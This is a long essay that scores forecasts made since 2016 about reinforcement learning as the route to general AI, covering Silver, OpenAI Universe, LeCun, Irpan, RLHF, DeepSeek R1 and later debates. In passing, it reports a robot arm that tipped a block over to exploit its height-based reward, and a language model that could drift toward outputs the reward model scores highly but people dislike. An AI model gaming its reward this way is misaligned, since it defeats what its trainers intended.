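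Many people had long expected machines to take over routine physical work first, office work later, and writing and art last. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to drive trucks by 2027 and write a bestseller by 2049. By the end of 2022, anyone could use Stable Diffusion to make a picture or ChatGPT to write a sonnet, but robots still couldn't reliably clear a dinner table.

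The expectation was reasonable in 2016, because it fit what had happened so far. Factory robots had been welding cars since the 1960s. But a welding robot repeats one movement on parts that arrive in exactly the right place, and most of the remaining physical work, such as plumbing or cleaning a hotel room, happens in places that nobody has arranged for a machine.

Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google's deep learning team, offered a different rule in 2016, which Marcus quotes with disapproval. Ng thought AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Writing an essay can fit this rule, even though it takes hours, because a language model writes one token at a time and a fluent writer often chooses the next word in less than a second. But people applying the rule in 2016 probably wouldn't have thought of dividing the task this way.

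Training data explains much of the reversal. People had put billions of pages of finished writing and captioned pictures online, but had kept almost no record of physical details such as how hard their fingers press when they peel an onion. Mistakes also do less harm on a screen, since a writer can throw away nine bad drafts and keep the tenth, while a robot that drops one plate in ten is too unreliable to use.

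A few people had expected something like this. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker applied the same idea to jobs, warning that machines threatened stock analysts and engineers but that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. He was right about gardeners and cooks, but receptionists now look much less safe because so much of their work is conversation.

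## Reinforcement learning as the route to general AI, 2016–2026

In 2016, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI expected general intelligence to come from reinforcement learning, and hardly anyone expected it to come from predicting text. The researchers had seen one kind of program learn dozens of Atari games from pixels and a score, and thought it would learn much more in richer environments. Critics answered that a score contains far too little information for a program to learn how the world works. Companies now train language models first on text and then with reinforcement learning, so both sides can claim to have been partly right.

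### DeepMind's equation

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, used the heading "AI = RL" in a 2015 talk. His *Tutorial* (2016) changed this to "RL + DL = general intelligence", where DL is deep learning. Reinforcement learning would set the goal of collecting as much reward as possible, and a deep network would learn to identify the information needed to reach it. Silver wanted a single agent that could solve any task a person can.

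In a post for DeepMind that June, Silver described the progress so far but gave no date for the general agent. Agents trained with a newer method, which ran many copies of an agent in parallel, had learned to navigate three-dimensional mazes from the screen image. Other agents controlled simulated bodies well enough to play a kind of football or run a slalom. DeepMind had also begun to train one network on several Atari games, whereas DQN had needed a new network for each. Apart from a recommendation system at Google, every success he listed came from a game or a simulation.

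### Universe

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI programs. It offered more than a thousand games and browser tasks such as filling in forms, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). A program received the pixels on the screen as input and sent back key presses and mouse movements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, expected Universe to lead to a general learning algorithm that people could apply to robotics, language "and whatever else". According to IT Pro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*, OpenAI aimed to build one agent that would quickly master unfamiliar environments, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence".

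In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, wrote that he thought Universe showed that laboratories would next compete over environments and computing power rather than fixed datasets. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon, was excited by Universe but doubted that it would lead to general AI. Programs that learn by trial and error make many errors, and she did not want a million students to miss out on learning fractions while a program worked out how to teach them.

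Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, had heard that the tasks in OpenAI's Universe were too difficult and that not much got done. For example, a program might have to type "Leeds" into a form before it receives any reward. If it presses keys at random from 26 letters and a space, it will get all five letters right about once in 14 million attempts, even if it has already clicked on the correct box. Until it succeeds, it has no reward to learn from. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on these browser tasks, gave much the same explanation in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and said he thought OpenAI had started on them far too early.

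### The robot hand

In OpenAI's other large test of the idea, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network entirely in simulation and then used it to control a real five-fingered hand. A network trained in one simulated world usually fails on a real robot, because no simulator gets friction, weight and timing exactly right. The team therefore used a program that started with a single simulated world and widened the range of conditions whenever the network performed well. The simulated cubes and hands varied so much that the network had to learn to adjust to each combination, and its memory allowed it to do this during an attempt.

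Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns of its faces, and 20% of the time with the hardest scrambles. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, so the network had learned only to handle the cube. The hand's dexterity was remarkable, but it usually dropped difficult cubes and was still far from being a useful robot.

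OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, recalled thinking that "we could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning" (Oitzman 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). He still believed in this approach for robots but thought it lacked something needed for general intelligence. Although he had expected the robots to generate their own data, he said that a lack of data had held back robotics, while OpenAI had made enormous progress wherever it had plenty (VentureBeat, *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*).

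### "Reward is enough"

A year after GPT-3, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the boldest version of the claim. It proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels. The paper argued that almost any reward could require such a range of abilities. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people to help it and set up a pebble-collecting company.

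They also conjectured that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would in practice become generally intelligent. The first claim is about how to explain intelligence, and could be true even if building anything that way were impractical. Evolution is the most encouraging example, since selection for reproductive success eventually produced people, but it took billions of years and happened across an entire planet. They gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and no date by which one would become generally intelligent.

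"Reward Is Enough" (2021) questioned whether predicting text would be enough for the full range of human language. People use language to achieve things, as a salesperson does when adjusting a pitch to the customer, and a new disease may call for explanations that no existing text contains. The paper suggested that learning from a fixed dataset worked only for problems whose solutions were already largely in the data.

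Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis of *Reward is enough* was too vague to mean much, and that its supporters merely repeated that reward could explain each ability. His objection has merit, because a believer can always blame an agent's failure to become intelligent on too simple an environment or too weak a learning algorithm. Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues for several rewards instead of a single number. A kitchen robot, for instance, might have separate scores for cleanliness and safety, so that cleaning the floor well couldn't make up for scalding a child. Slides for a 2025 course at McGill University describe *Reward is enough* as a thought experiment, which is probably the fairest description.

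### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, had made nearly the opposite forecast in 2016. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes him comparing intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, in which a machine finds patterns in unlabelled data, was the bulk of the cake. Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

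In his slides for *A Path to AI* (2017), LeCun explained his reasoning by estimating how many bits of information each kind of training supplies. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
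| Supervised learning | A label or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised learning | Any missing part of the input, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |

He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so setting them all from experience would take roughly 10⁵ numbers a second. Only the senses supply that much, because rewards such as food and praise come far too rarely.

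The same comparison works for text. If a language model typically gives the right token a probability of 10%, each token supplies about 3.3 bits, and a document of 10,000 tokens supplies about 33,000. An answer of the same length to a mathematics problem, marked only right or wrong, supplies one bit at most. LeCun acknowledged in his slides that the bits from unsupervised learning are unreliable. Many of the 33,000 bits concern trivial choices of wording, so a few rewards for exactly what the trainer wants to improve can be very valuable to a model that already knows a lot.

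LeCun was right about the kind of learning but mostly wrong about the data. He expected machines to acquire common sense by watching the world, and he worked on predicting video. He called generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them, "extremely promising" for this. Learning from text succeeded first, and it didn't require adversarial networks. One of his examples of common sense was working out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". By 2020 GPT-3 could answer nearly nine in ten questions of this sort correctly, though some of them had appeared in its training text.

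### Irpan's numbers

LeCun said that his cake analogy wasn't an attack on reinforcement learning, though he also wrote in his slides that the usual methods worked in games but didn't really work in the real world. Alex Irpan, who worked on robots at Google, supplied much of the evidence for that claim. He wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

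His first complaint was that reinforcement learning needed too much practice. The best Atari system of the day needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match people on the typical game, which most people pick up in minutes. An earlier system had needed 70 million frames. Teaching simulated figures to run over obstacles had taken 64 processors more than 100 hours, while older methods that planned ahead with a simulator could produce comparable movements without any training.

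Rewards were also hard to design. One team wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. If the team had rewarded only a finished stack, the arm might never have made one by chance.

The results were unreliable even on easy problems with good rewards. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started from, and three attempts failed. Researchers in the field counted a 30% failure rate as success, though in supervised learning he would have taken it as proof of a bug. He found only two practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, both at Google. One reduced data centres' electricity use and the other helped to design neural networks.

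Irpan thought the method might improve, and advised people to ask him again in a few years. His suggestions included using it only to fine-tune programs that had already reached a reasonable starting point through other training, and learning the reward from human judgements. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* likewise criticised systems that start with no knowledge, comparing them to someone who plays thousands of rounds of a board game without asking how to win.

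Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan described, including the need for so much practice. Much of this progress was real, but it did not make Universe's tasks solvable from scratch. The changes Irpan had suggested led to the breakthrough in practical use.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like one. About 900 answers were enough. OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

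1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to predict them.
2. The model produced several responses to each new request, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the "reward model", learned to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred. If it gives one response a score of 2 and another a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, of the time.
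3. The language model wrote more responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The third step also penalized the model for becoming too different from the version trained in the first step. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce odd responses that the reward model scored highly but no person would like.

OpenAI's contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning step took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3. ChatGPT used nearly the same method. LeCun had compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, and its share of the computing was indeed small, but it did a great deal to turn a text predictor into a product.

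### Learning from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers, so training need not rely on human preferences, which are a poor guide to whether a long proof is correct. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published few details of the training.

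The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. It began with a pre-trained model and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, with its reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with a further reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format.
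3. Each answer's reward is compared with the group's by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets 0.75/0.43 = 1.7 and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 = −0.6.
4. Training makes every token in the answers with positive values more likely and every token in the others less likely.

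Nobody grades the reasoning itself. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME (a later version of the paper, in *Nature*, gives 77.9%). Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also switched languages mid-reasoning. For the public version, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable solutions and later added more rounds of both supervised training and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary chatbot built on the same pre-trained model.

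| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1's training included about 800,000 written examples, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero's improvement does. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program could check the answers, and small on factual questions, where reasoning does little to make up for a missing fact.

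### Why it worked this time

Pre-training solved the problem that had made Universe fail. A network that starts with random weights almost never succeeds at a hard task, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. If a correct solution needs 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, such a network would produce it about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. A pre-trained model already writes plausible mathematics, and many different solutions lead to the right answer. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one success, so training can begin at once.

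Isa Fulford, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, made the same point in an interview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. She said a model must be able to complete basic versions of the tasks before reinforcement learning starts. The agent, released in 2025, operates a computer much as Universe's programs were supposed to, and its developers codenamed that part of it "World of Bits 2", after Universe's browser tasks. They let the model experiment with its tools, and they grade only the result. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with much smaller models also support Fulford's point, since they produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

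The new agent also used far more computing power. One developer's rough guess was 100,000 times as much as the 2017 work. More computing power alone would not have made Universe succeed, because typing one correct ten-letter word at random takes about 200 trillion attempts, and a useful task on a computer requires many such steps.

Even after pre-training, sparse rewards remain an obstacle on problems the model almost never solves. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost always contain no success. All the rewards in the group will then be equal, and the model will learn nothing from that problem.

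### New abilities or old ones?

This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or just makes it use what it already knows more reliably. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Imagine a test with two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
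|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | Over 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training more than doubled the ordinary score, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all. Yue's team found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. Models that instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions did gain new abilities.

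Lucky guesses complicate this result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. The Tsinghua team checked some of the reasoning by hand, and also found a similar pattern in programming, where guessing hardly ever works. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an AIME attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on how accurately that model judged it.

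Rulin Shao and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out abilities a model already has. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something Qwen could already do, such as working through a problem in computer code. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other companies' models. These results are a good reason to distrust experiments that use only Qwen, but they don't show that correct rewards never teach a model anything.

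Other experiments did find new abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for far longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented text-changing functions with meaningless names, so that no model could have seen them in pre-training. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of functions. The model could then apply longer chains of functions than it had practised. Training on written solutions to the same pairs did not produce this ability.

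Experiments at Carnegie Mellon help reconcile these results. In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning gave models new ability when the problems were just beyond what they could do reliably. It added little when pre-training had already covered the problems or when they were much too hard. Most of the mathematics in the Tsinghua experiments was probably familiar to the models, while Yuan's functions were new combinations of known parts. People also solve many new problems by combining known parts, so a model that only recombines old skills could still become much more capable.

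### What the forecasters thought later

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", published in April 2025, Silver and Sutton argued that AI had nearly used up the best human data, and that agents would soon learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards taken from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. This is a softer claim than "Reward is enough", since AlphaProof began with human work. In early 2026 Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his new company, Ineffable Intelligence.

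Sutton conceded less in an interview with Patel that September. He said that language models imitate people and have no goals in the outside world, so no outcome can show whether they were right. He also rejected adding reinforcement learning to a language model, because he thought researchers who begin with human knowledge always get attached to it and then lose to methods that scale better. The first objection is much stronger against pre-training than against R1, whose rewards depended on whether its answers were right. The second could still prove correct, but no agent trained without human data has come near the range of tasks a language model can do.

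Karpathy told Patel a month later that reinforcement learning was "terrible", and that everything before it had been much worse. He objected that when a long answer is right, training reinforces every step in it, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would work out which steps had helped. This is a version of LeCun's objection, because the trainer is trying to improve thousands of choices with a single score. Karpathy thought agents that could replace an employee were about a decade away.

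LeCun left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, which builds models that predict how the physical world will change. In 2026 he still said that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Yet these models are the best evidence for his own forecast, because pre-training on text fits his cake analogy well. He can reply that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching things, and the poor state of household robots gives that argument some support.

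Irpan kept his argument but moved his dates earlier. In 2020 he gave a 10% chance that AI would match people at nearly all economically valuable work by 2035, and in January 2024 he changed the year to 2028, still at 10%. He made the 2020 revision partly because unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Capability | Date | Method | Consequence |
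|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, 2016 | One agent for any human-level task: not yet, though one model now does a great many | None | Half right: reinforcement learning matters, but after pre-training | Benefits in fields such as healthcare: too vague to score |
| OpenAI on Universe, 2016 | Agents that can use unfamiliar software: right | None; it took about nine years | Wrong to start from scratch | The algorithm would spread to language: the reverse happened |
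| *Reward is enough*, 2021 | General intelligence from reward: open | None | Wrong so far about where to start | None |
| LeCun, 2016 | Common sense from prediction: largely right | None | Right about prediction, wrong about video | None |
| Irpan, 2018 | Few practical uses for the time being: right | Ask again in "a few years": right | Right about fine-tuning and learned rewards | Most people should use something else: right at the time |

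Silver and his colleagues deserve more credit than the table suggests for saying in 2021 that text prediction alone would not be enough. Companies now spend heavily on the trial-and-error learning they recommended. Reinforcement learning, which LeCun compared to the cherry on a cake, has also become a larger part of training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing power as pre-training. Clark's forecast that laboratories would compete over environments has also come true, as AI companies now pay start-ups to build practice websites and office software for their agents. For several years before that, however, fixed collections of text decided the competition.

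Irpan has the best record, partly because he forecast the least. He described existing systems and listed several possible remedies, so he had more than one chance to be right. Even so, a student who read him in 2018 would have learned to look for a good starting point before adding rewards, while one who followed the Universe announcement might have spent years waiting for a program to discover the right keystrokes by trial and error.
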